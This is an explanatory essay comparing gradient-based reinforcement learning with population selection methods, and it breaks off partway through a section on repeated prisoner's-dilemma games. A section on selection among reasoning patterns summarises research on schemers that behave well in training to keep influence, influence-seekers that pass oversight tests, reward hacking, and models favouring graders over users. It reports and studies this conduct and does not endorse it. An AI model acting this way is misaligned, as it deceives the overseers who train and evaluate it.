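# How population selection and single-agent gradient training shape the behaviour of AI agents

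## How single agents and populations of agents are trained

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more of it. Developers can train a single agent by adjusting it in small steps, in whatever direction seems likely to raise its reward. Or they can run a population of agents on the task, copy the better ones, delete the worse ones and vary the copies. Either method can produce an agent that scores well. If two agents trained by different methods reach the same score, do they also behave alike in situations neither met in training?

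Models with equal scores can still behave differently, at least in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples instead of by acting. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They showed that such models can behave very differently once in use, even when only the random seed used in training differs. Whether gradient training and selection produce predictably different behaviour at equal scores is a further question.

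### Rewards, policies and dispositions

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Training changes the network's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. The reward is a score for what the agent does. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a home cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The goal is to maximise total reward over the long run, so a good policy may accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

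In a population, the corresponding quantity is fitness, which determines how many copies of an agent enter the next generation. Fitness is often the total reward over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. It can also differ from reward, and some of the methods below make use of that difference.

A disposition is a tendency in behaviour that appears across many situations, including ones the agent never met in training. For example, handling every fragile object slowly, even kinds that are new to the robot, is a disposition, unlike putting one mug in one sink.

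Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing the task the designers intended. Dharna and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for how little clutter is visible could hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward, the one the agent trains on, unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies that may choose their actions with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless for comparing policies. But a training run visits only a few of those policies, and the training method may affect which ones.

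### Training one agent by gradient

Take the cleaning robot at a single moment, with the mug in its gripper. Its policy assigns probabilities to the available movements, say 60% to moving left and 40% to moving right. The robot draws one at random, carries on, and collects whatever reward follows. If things went better than usual for that situation, training changes the parameters so that the same movement becomes a little more probable there. If they went worse, it becomes a little less probable. A policy-gradient method averages these corrections over a large batch of moments and then takes one small step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of the direction of that step, which in slightly simpler notation is

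$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The term with the gradient sign $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The advantage $A_i$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation, and it can be negative. Dividing the sum of the terms by $N$, the number of moments in the batch, gives their average.

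Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization) in that paper. It is designed to let developers take several steps on the same batch of data, which often produces destructively large changes with the plain formula. PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one. Once a good action has become, say, 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not improve the objective, and a similar limit applies to making a bad action less probable. PPO normally also trains a value function, which predicts future reward and supplies the baseline for the advantage. Many "actors" may gather data in parallel, but they all run the same policy, so this is still single-agent training.

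For language models the usual alternative is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which drops the value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath runs, and a reward model scores each one. GRPO turns each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. The objective also keeps the model near a reference version of itself by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's.

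The "group" in GRPO is a set of answers that one policy generates, not a group of agents. No agents compete with each other, and none are copied or deleted.

### Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

The most basic form of population selection is the genetic algorithm. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used a deliberately simple one in *Deep Neuroevolution*. It starts with a population of networks, each with its own parameters, and runs every network on the task to measure its fitness. The top scorers become parents. The algorithm fills the next generation by repeatedly picking a parent at random, copying it, and adding a little random noise to all the copy's parameters. One place goes to an unaltered copy of the best network, a practice known as elitism. Because a lucky episode could make a mediocre network look like the best, Such and colleagues ran the top ten of each generation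 through 30 more episodes before choosing which one to copy unaltered. Many genetic algorithms also combine the parameters of two parents, but theirs did not. The algorithm computes no gradients, so all improvement comes from selecting among randomly mutated networks.

Evolution strategies, or ES, look similar at first. In the version by Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, each round starts from one list of parameters. The algorithm makes many randomly perturbed copies, runs each on the task for a score, and then moves the original towards the perturbations that scored well:

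$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a random perturbation, $\sigma$ sets its size, $F_i$ is the score of the copy with parameters $\theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. Salimans and colleagues draw the perturbations in opposite pairs, $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. If the copy perturbed by $\varepsilon$ scores 3 and the copy perturbed by $-\varepsilon$ scores 1, the pair adds $3\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 2\varepsilon$ to the sum, which shifts the parameters towards the better copy.

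Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the same procedure to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per round. They rescaled the scores within each round and had every copy always choose its most probable next word, so that all the randomness came from the parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) uses essentially the same update.

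ES is a borderline case of a population method. It scores a population in every round, but it uses the scores to estimate a gradient, then discards the copies and keeps a single parent, slightly moved. Such and colleagues class it as gradient-based for this reason. They liken it to finite differences, which involves changing a quantity slightly and measuring how the result changes, and *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the two estimates converge as the population grows. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, think this comparison obscures a difference in what is optimised. Finite differences relies on tiny changes, while ES makes larger ones and so raises the average score of a cloud of perturbed copies. That average may not be highest where the score of the single policy at the centre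 is highest. ES is therefore a gradient method with an unusual objective, and it does not represent selection in general well.

### Population-based training, self-play and leagues

Population-based training (PBT) combines the two approaches. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) run ordinary gradient learners in parallel, between 10 and 80 in their reinforcement-learning experiments. Each learner has its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of its parameter updates. After a period of training (one to ten million steps in these experiments), the algorithm ranks the learners by recent reward. It replaces the parameters and settings of a learner in the bottom 20% with those of one drawn at random from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and gradient training resumes.

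Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe this as an outer loop of selection around an inner loop of ordinary learning. They stress that the outer loop copies parameters as well as settings, so a successful learner's copies inherit what it has learned. The inner loop's reward and the outer loop's fitness, or their equivalents, can also be different quantities. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models, the gradient steps followed the usual training objective, while selection used BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient training usually cannot optimise directly.

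In self-play, an agent trains against its current policy or an earlier version of it. In the simplest form, the current policy plays both sides of a game, a gradient step makes the winning moves more probable, and the slightly stronger policy becomes the next opponent. Dharna and colleagues describe the self-play behind AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go programs, as small discoveries that build on each other millions of times. Because the opponent is always similar to the agent, a weakness they share may go unexploited.

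League play trains an agent against a maintained pool of opponents. In a typical round, the learner draws an opponent from the pool, plays against it, and takes gradient steps based on the result. From time to time, the developers freeze a copy of the learner and add it to the pool. They also train some members only to find weaknesses in the others. A fixed policy's exploitability is how much such a specialist can gain against it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II, is the best-known example of an agent trained in a league.

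### The three ingredients

"Population training" can therefore mean quite different things, and a claim about its effects may really concern only one of three ingredients.

One is random change to parameters instead of actions. Every method here needs some randomness to discover anything, and Salimans and colleagues point out that policy gradients and ES both work by adding noise and averaging over it. Policy gradients add the noise to the actions, while ES adds it to the parameters. Noise in the actions makes the cleaning robot jerk left at one moment and right at the next, whereas noise in the parameters produces a slightly different robot that might lean left throughout the episode. Milano and Nolfi (2022) write in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the amount of noise in PPO starts high and usually shrinks during training,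 while in ES it stays constant. Parameter noise does not require a population, however. Milano and Nolfi mention reinforcement-learning methods that perturb the parameters of a single policy.

A policy gradient gives credit to particular actions, whereas copying and culling acts on whole agents. Copying an agent copies all its traits. For example, if agents that score well also tend to be aggressive towards newcomers, aggression spreads even though no one intended it. A correlated trait is one that changes under selection because it varies together with the trait being selected.

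Varying an agent's opponents or partners changes its experience, and therefore what a high score means, but not the method used to update its parameters. A single gradient learner can train against a hundred opponents, while the thousand networks in a genetic algorithm may each play a single-player video game without interacting.

| Method | Random changes to parameters | Copying and culling | Varied opponents or partners | What improves the parameters |
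|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (PPO, GRPO) | No, the noise is in the actions | No | Only if the task supplies them | Gradient |
| Genetic algorithm | Yes | Yes | Only if the task supplies them | Selection among mutants |
| ES | Yes | No lasting copies; one parent continues | Only if the task supplies them | Gradient estimated from perturbed copies |
| PBT | No, it perturbs settings | Yes | Only if the task supplies them | Gradient, with selection on top |
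| Self-play | Usually no | Saved copies may serve as opponents; no culling | Only itself and its past versions | Usually gradient |
| League play | Usually no | Saved copies serve as opponents; culling is optional | Yes | Usually gradient |

The bottom row is the most likely to mislead. League agents usually learn by gradient, just as a lone PPO agent does, and the population supplies their opponents. If a league produces a more robust player, that is evidence about the effect of training against varied opponents, but little evidence about the effect of selection.

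### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference in behaviour to the training method, an experimenter must hold constant the task, the reward, the model and the amount of computation. Each of these is somewhat harder to hold constant than it sounds.

Comparing training methods on the same task also requires testing them under the same conditions. Such and colleagues tested their agents from random starting positions in Atari video games, but had to compare them with published results for a gradient method tested from positions that human players had reached. Differences in reward also complicate comparisons. Milano and Nolfi recommend fitting the reward function to the algorithm, which is good advice for getting the best performance but bad advice for comparing dispositions, since any difference might then come from the reward. Extra penalties cause the same problem. In one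 of the tasks that Qiu and colleagues studied, some of the GRPO runs had a KL penalty and the ES runs had none, so the two methods were not always optimising the same objective.

The model is the easiest part to match across training methods. Lehman and colleagues gave all their methods the same network of about 167,000 parameters. They also used a genetic algorithm as a control for evolution strategies (ES), because it perturbs parameters with the same kind of noise but does not average over the perturbed copies. This helps isolate the effect of averaging. Krueger and colleagues similarly add population-based training (PBT) to a learner without changing its reward or loss.

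Computation is harder to equalise because it can be counted in at least two ways. An experimenter can allow each method the same number of attempts at the task or the same amount of computer work. ES needs less work per attempt because it has no value function and skips backpropagation, the calculation that gradient training uses to trace a result back to each parameter. Salimans and colleagues put the saving at roughly a factor of three. Allowing equal attempts therefore favours the gradient method, and Milano and Nolfi criticise an earlier comparison for this reason. Tuning also uses computation. Qiu and colleagues gave both sides the same number of sample evaluations, but they searched for good settings separately in each PPO and GRPO experiment and used a single fixed set for ES. This unequal tuning probably helped the gradient methods, if anything.

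Two agents trained with the same amount of computation often reach different levels of skill, and a clumsy agent behaves differently from an expert one however each was trained. Lehman and colleagues compared policies of similar performance, all able to make a simulated humanoid walk competently, and then looked at their other properties. Matching performance seems better than matching computation for studying dispositions, provided the experimenter also reports how much computation was used to train each agent.

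A comparison of the two methods also has to rule out chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that in supervised learning, changing only the random seed can change how a model behaves outside its training. If the same is true of agents, comparing one gradient-trained agent with one evolved agent proves very little. Each method needs several runs, and the difference between the methods has to be large relative to the variation within each.

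## What theory says each method favours

Much of the same mathematics describes both population selection, which copies good agents and deletes bad ones, and gradient training, which adjusts a single agent in small steps. If the two methods produce different dispositions, the cause must therefore be something more specific than selection. Theory suggests a few possible causes. Some researchers also argue that a kind of selection happens inside a single neural network.

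### The Price equation

The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is any numerical trait, $w$ is an agent's fitness, and a bar marks a population average. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term is the effect of transmission, which is any difference $\Delta z$ between a parent and its copies.

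Suppose three cleaning robots have fitness 1, 2 and 3, and only the fittest hides clutter under the table, so their trait values are 0, 0 and 1. The average trait is 1/3 and the average fitness is 2. The covariance is the average of the products $wz$ minus the product of the two averages, or 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Dividing by the average fitness gives 1/6, so the average trait rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Counting the copies gives the same answer, since three of the six robots in the next generation hide clutter. But if one of those three copies does not hide clutter, the transmission term is −1/6 and the average trait stays at 1/3.

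Fitness in the Price equation is the number of copies an agent leaves. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) points out that fitness matches relative performance only when performance accounts for everything that affects copying. If a robot can avoid deletion without performing well, for example by appearing busy during inspections, that also counts towards its fitness.

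Frank derives from the Price equation a general form for learning updates, $\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$. Here $f$ is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, the matrix $M$ rescales and redirects $f$, $b$ covers additions such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise. For a population, $f$ contains regression slopes and $M$ is the covariance matrix of the members' parameters. As the members become more alike, the regression slopes turn into ordinary gradients, and the same form describes updates to a single set of parameters. Natural selection, Newton's method, stochastic gradient descent and the optimiser Adam are all special cases.

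Frank says this law is "not an empirical hypothesis", so it cannot predict which dispositions a method will produce. But it does show one difference between the methods. Selection can change a population only in traits on which its members differ. If all three robots hide clutter, the covariance is zero, and selection cannot remove the habit until a mutation produces a robot without it. A single gradient learner also needs variation, but it gets this from its own actions, so it can unlearn the habit if it sometimes happens to put things away properly.

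### Selection among the actions of one policy

A policy that chooses actions at random resembles a population, with probabilities in place of population shares. In one special case the correspondence is exact. Suppose the robot is in a single situation and its policy stores one number $\theta_a$ for each action $a$. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities $\pi_a = e^{\theta_a}/\sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. Let $r_a$ be the reward for action $a$ and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward.

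The slope of $\bar r$ with respect to $\theta_a$ is $\pi_a(r_a-\bar r)$, and the plain policy gradient changes $\theta_a$ at that rate. The natural policy gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. For a softmax policy this correction cancels the factor $\pi_a$, so $\theta_a$ changes at the rate $r_a-\bar r$. Translated into probabilities, with a dot for the rate of change, the result is

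$$\dot\pi_a = \pi_a\,(r_a-\bar r)$$

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for types that reproduce in proportion to their fitness. Here it describes selection among the actions of a single agent. The average of any trait $z$ of those actions changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)$, as in the Price equation without its transmission term.

The plain gradient keeps the extra probability factor:

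$$\dot\pi_a = \pi_a\Big(\pi_a(r_a-\bar r)-\sum_b \pi_b^2\,(r_b-\bar r)\Big)$$

The plain gradient slows the growth of rare actions. For example, suppose three actions have probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50% and rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. Under the replicator equation, the rare best action grows at a relative rate of about 0.60, and the action worth 0.8 grows at about 0.40. Under the plain gradient, the rates are about 0.01 and 0.20. The action worth 0.8 now grows faster because the policy tries it more often. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" in a toy model of how a starting point affects later training. Weighting updates by how often the policy tries each action is one way such dynamics can arise.

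A genetic algorithm has no such factor. Once an agent scores well, the algorithm copies it at the next opportunity, however unusual the agent is. This gives some reason, though not a strong one, to expect gradient-trained agents to stay closer to their starting behaviour than evolved agents do. Real networks share parameters across situations, and PPO and Adam both alter the plain gradient, so neither formula holds exactly in practice.

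### Why evolution strategies favour flat regions

A clearer difference comes from noise in the parameters. ES maximises the average score of a cloud of perturbed copies, and a short calculation shows what this adds to the ordinary objective:

$$\mathrm{E}[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)] \approx F(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\theta)$$

Here $F$ is the score and $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $F$, and its trace $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the curvatures along each parameter. The formula comes from expanding $F$ around $\theta$ to second order. The first-order term averages to zero because $\varepsilon$ has mean 0, which leaves the curvature term. At a peak the score curves downwards, so the trace is negative and acts as a penalty on sharp peaks.

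Take a policy with one parameter and two bell-shaped peaks in its score, far apart. One has height 10 and width 0.1, the other height 8 and width 1. Averaging over noise of size $\sigma$ reduces a peak of height $h$ and width $s$ to $hs/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the narrow peak drops to about 7.1, while the broad one stays at about 8.0. ES therefore rates the broad peak higher, although the best single policy is on the narrow one. The preference switches at a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.076, and below that ES also rates the narrow peak higher. (The second-order formula would put the narrow peak at 5, because it becomes inaccurate once the noise is as wide as the peak.)

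Lehman and colleagues show the same effect on two-dimensional toy landscapes. One is a hill whose summit they flattened to a score of zero, leaving a ring of high scores around a hole. With $\sigma=0.16$, ES settles in the hole. The copies around it score well, but the policy at the centre, the one a developer would normally keep, has the lowest score available. With $\sigma=0.002$, ES sits on the edge of the hole, much as finite differences does. On a narrowing path to higher scores, ES with large noise stops early, while finite differences follows the path to its end.

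Large noise helps in other cases. ES with $\sigma=0.18$ can cross a zero-score gap in the landscape because some of its copies land on the far side. Finite differences also crosses the gap if Lehman and colleagues add enough momentum, but it then also runs past an edge with nothing beyond it. ES stops at that edge because none of its copies find anything better.

These pictures are two-dimensional, but networks have many thousands of parameters. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* proves that when the number of dimensions $n$ is large, nearly all random perturbations have about the same length, $\sigma\sqrt n$. They therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere, and finite differences with steps of that length gives the same update direction as ES. If the score barely curves over that distance, both methods approximate the ordinary policy gradient, and the preference for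 flat regions disappears.

The size of the effect depends on how the typical length of a perturbation, $\sigma\sqrt n$, compares with the scale on which the score changes. For the 167,000-parameter network that Lehman and colleagues trained with $\sigma=0.02$, this length is about 8. One cannot tell from theory whether that is small for a given network, but they found their ES-trained walkers more tolerant of parameter noise than gradient-trained ones.

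Tolerance of parameter noise is also a rather narrow kind of robustness. A network can keep working after random changes to its parameters and still fail against an unfamiliar opponent. Policy gradients also produce tolerance of noise in the actions, because they average over that noise. For example, a robot whose arm sometimes jerks at random will learn to carry mugs well away from the table's edge. If the noise shrinks later in training, the robot has less reason to be cautious.

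### Survival of the flattest

A genetic algorithm's objective does not average scores, but frequent mutation can have a similar effect by changing how many working copies each agent leaves. Suppose agents of one type each leave ten copies per generation and mutation ruins half of them, while agents of another type leave eight and mutation ruins 5%. The first type leaves 5 working copies per parent and the second leaves 7.6. Starting from equal numbers, the second type outnumbers the first by about 66 to 1 after ten generations. If mutation ruined only a tenth as many copies of each type, the first would leave 9.5 working copies per parent and the second about 8, so the first type would outnumber the second.

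In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues studied digital organisms, which are small self-copying computer programs. They found that at high mutation rates, slower replicators could displace faster ones if mutations harmed the slower ones less. They named this effect "survival of the flattest".

Lehman and colleagues add the condition that the algorithm must not use elitism, which preserves an unaltered copy of the best network. That copy keeps a narrow peak occupied however badly its mutants do. The small design choice of whether to use elitism can therefore matter more than whether the method uses a population.

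High fitness spreads a trait only if copies inherit that trait. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) gives an extreme example. In it, every copy has a 1% chance of being type A and a 99% chance of being type B, whatever its parent was. Type A then stays at 1% of the population even if it is far fitter.

### Correlated traits

In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold set out a method for separating selection on a trait itself from the changes it undergoes because it is correlated with others. If copies inherit their parents' traits unchanged, the changes in all the average traits are

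$$\Delta\bar z = P\beta$$

where $P$ is the covariance matrix of the traits. Each entry of $\beta$ is the slope of relative fitness on one trait with the others held fixed. This has the same form as Frank's $Mf$, with traits in place of parameters.

Suppose skill at cleaning and aggression towards newcomers each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.6. Skill raises fitness with a slope of 0.5, and aggression lowers it with a slope of −0.2. Average skill then increases by $0.5-0.6\times0.2=0.38$, and average aggression by $0.6\times0.5-0.2=0.10$. Aggression increases even though it lowers an agent's fitness, because more skilled agents tend to be more aggressive.

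Gradient training can also produce side effects. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes any other measure of behaviour, $z$, by roughly $\alpha\,\nabla z\cdot\nabla F$, which is zero if no parameter affects both $z$ and the score. In a population, two traits can spread together without sharing any parameters, because the same successful ancestor had both, as with the robot that hid clutter.

Coincidences like this are common in populations as small as those Jaderberg and colleagues used. Among 10 unrelated agents, two independent traits typically correlate at about 0.33, positively or negatively, and among 80 agents at about 0.11. As copying continues, the whole population may come to descend from one agent and so share its quirks.

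A single gradient-trained agent may also keep quirks from its random starting parameters if they don't affect its reward, so the persistence of quirks under selection doesn't show that selection produces stranger agents. Theory supports the more limited prediction that a trait that spreads by coincidence should become more common in some runs and less common in others, while a trait that shares a cause with success should become more common in most runs.

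### When fitness depends on the other agents

On a fixed task, average reward never falls under the replicator equation. When the trait $z$ is reward, its average grows at a rate of $\mathrm{Cov}(r,r)$, which is the variance of reward and cannot be negative. This guarantee no longer holds once an agent's fitness depends on which other agents are in the population.

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of cycling under selection. Let a win be worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and suppose half the population plays rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. Rock then averages 0, paper +1/4 and scissors −1/4, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors does best, and once scissors is common, rock does. The population's average fitness is always zero. Under the replicator equation, the shares cycle indefinitely, and selection does not steadily increase any fixed quantity.

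Farzulla studies a general version of the equation that includes mutation and in which fitness can depend on the population's make-up. This version is not guaranteed to converge or to have a potential, meaning a single quantity that steadily increases as the population changes. Farzulla proves that it converges when fitness and mutation are fixed and mutation can eventually lead from any type to any other.

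The objective shifts because the opponents change, not because selection copies agents. Two gradient learners playing rock-paper-scissors can also chase each other's strategies, while a genetic algorithm on a single-player game has a fixed objective.

Culling adds an incentive to sabotage rivals when agents can affect each other. If a developer keeps the better of two robots, a robot can survive by raising its own score or by lowering its rival's. Taking two points from the rival improves its chances more than earning one point. A gradient learner gains nothing from sabotage unless sabotage raises its own reward. The incentive should matter most in small populations whose members compete for a few places, because in a large population harming one rival barely changes an agent's rank.

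### Selection among patterns of reasoning

Some AI safety researchers apply the idea of selection to what happens inside a single AI. In the behavioural selection model, selection acts on patterns of computation that influence the AI's behaviour. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. When an action is rewarded, gradient training strengthens whatever in the network made that action more probable. A pattern therefore gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

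Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the motivations that would do best under this process into three families. Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at something else closely tied to having influence in the finished model. Schemers have some other long-term goal and behave well in training to keep their influence, which serves that goal. The third family is a patchwork of narrower drives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. These labels describe how a model acts and don't require it to have feelings or a conscious plan.

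Suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing tests, some of which contain mistakes. A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a suitable patchwork would all learn to pass the faulty tests too, so the reward would not favour any of the three over the others. An agent that aimed only to write correct code would score lower than all of them. Redwood Research argues that the outcome among the high scorers depends on what it calls "implicit priors", such as how simple a motivation is. Unlike a fitness-seeker, a schemer must also reason that reward is worth pursuing only while it serves the long-term goal. If training never exercises that condition, the agent may lose it and become a plain fitness-seeker.

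Fitness-seekers can differ in what they pursue. A reward-seeker in the usual sense pursues the reward for the whole episode. Another kind pursues only the return on its current action, $G_t = r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The two behave identically when a language model gets a single reward at the end and there is no discounting, but they behave differently when different actions receive different rewards. Redwood Research thinks an agent that cares only about its current action might be less likely to attempt a takeover, since one action is rarely enough for a takeover.

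Gradient training acts on reward, while developers decide which models to keep based on what they can see. An influence-seeker would give up reward to keep its influence over the model that developers finally deploy. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believes the offer would set its reward to the maximum. An influence-seeker would decline, because developers might not deploy a model that accepted. If developers discard every model that accepts, they remove the reward-seekers that reveal themselves and may keep influence-seekers or schemers.

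Redwood Research presents these as idealised cases with blurry boundaries and says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when they would. In the model, each attempt at a task involves reasoning about reward with probability $p$. The expected reward is $pR+(1-p)L$, where $R$ is the average reward with such reasoning and $L$ the average without it. If $R$ is larger than $L$, training raises $p$. Training also raises $L$, as the agent learns habits that suit the particular task. If $L$ catches up with $R$ before $p$ has grown much, reasoning about reward never becomes common.

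More varied training can change the outcome of this race. If reasoning about reward carries over from one environment to the next but task-specific habits do not, each added environment speeds up the growth of $p$ but does little for each $L$. The model's main result is that a lower starting probability requires more environments, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

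The extra factor in the plain policy gradient would produce such a line. With that factor, a behaviour that starts at probability $p_0$ becomes common in a time roughly proportional to $1/p_0$. If the number of environments multiplies the speed, a behaviour that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments to become common in the same time. Under the replicator equation, the time grows only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$, so lowering the starting probability from 1% to 0.1% would require only about 1.5 times as many. The details of the update rule could therefore matter a good deal for whether reward-seeking appears.

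The toy model assumes both the early advantage of reward-seeking and its better transfer, so it cannot show that either is real. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is more empirical. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. Like the toy model, it predicts that more varied training, with the amount of computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

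Direct evidence of reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favoured. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers, but did not find the effect. Both results fit the theory, in which the outcome depends on starting probabilities and on the variety of training. For that reason, neither result tests the theory very hard until someone measures those quantities in the same models.

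### The genome bottleneck

A common objection to drawing conclusions about gradient training from evolution is that the two work on very different things. The human genome has about three billion letters, less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so evolution could not specify each connection. It selected genes that build a brain, and the brain then learned from experience. Gradient training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, in response to particular actions, over many thousands of steps. On this view, the fact that humans pursue many things besides reproduction is weak evidence about what a gradient-trained network will pursue, and developers have much finer control than evolution had.

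This is a good objection to analogies with human evolution, but it doesn't distinguish between the two ways of training AI agents. Most population methods for AI have no such bottleneck because they vary or copy a network's parameters directly. A bottleneck would appear if developers selected only the training settings and trained each new agent from scratch.

Direct access to the parameters gives gradient training an advantage in assigning credit. A policy gradient can use a single final score to change each parameter according to how it affected the actions. Gradient training should therefore leave fewer useless traits that persist only because a successful agent happened to have them.

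Gradient training does little to determine which motivation lies behind a rewarded action. The behavioural selection model applies to any training process that strengthens whatever produced high-scoring behaviour, even without a genome. If one coding agent passes a faulty test out of habit and another passes it in pursuit of reward, they get the same score, and adjusting every parameter directly does not make that score more informative about their motivations.

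## Repeated games: cooperation against one learner and in a population

An agent's behaviour depends on both the opponents it trains against and the rule that updates it. Repeated games help separate the two influences because they are simple enough to work out exactly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet once will both defect. In the repeated version, the players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

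### A strategy that fixes the split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a class of strategies that they called zero-determinant, after a step in their proof. A player who uses one can force a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. Some of these strategies are extortionate. With an extortion factor of 3, the relation is

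$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

where $s_X$ is the extortioner's average score per round and $s_Y$ the opponent's. Both scores are measured from 1, the payoff for mutual defection, so the extortioner gains three times as much as the opponent from any cooperation between them.

The strategy needs to remember only the last round. Let $D = (x - 1) - 3(y - 1)$, where $x$ is the extortioner's payoff in that round and $y$ is the opponent's.

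| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff | $D$ | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if not, plus $D/26$. The extortioner's cooperation is therefore expected to change by $D/26$ from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because cooperation can't rise or fall indefinitely. So $D$ also averages zero, which is the relation above. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof along these lines. The argument works for any opponent, and Press and Dyson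 also prove that a longer memory would not help the opponent.

### One learner against a fixed extortioner

Suppose the extortioner never changes, and a single learner adjusts its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. The learner starts by always defecting, so both players earn 1.

If the learner now cooperates once after a round of mutual defection, it earns 0 in that round instead of 1. The extortioner responds by cooperating with probability 7/26, and once it has started, it continues with probability 1/2 after each round in which the learner defects. The expected number of rounds in which only the extortioner cooperates is therefore 7/13. The learner earns 5 instead of 1 in each such round, so its net gain is 28/13 − 1 = 15/13. The extortioner gains 4 − 7/13 = 45/13, three times as much. The learner's gradient therefore points towards cooperation from the start.

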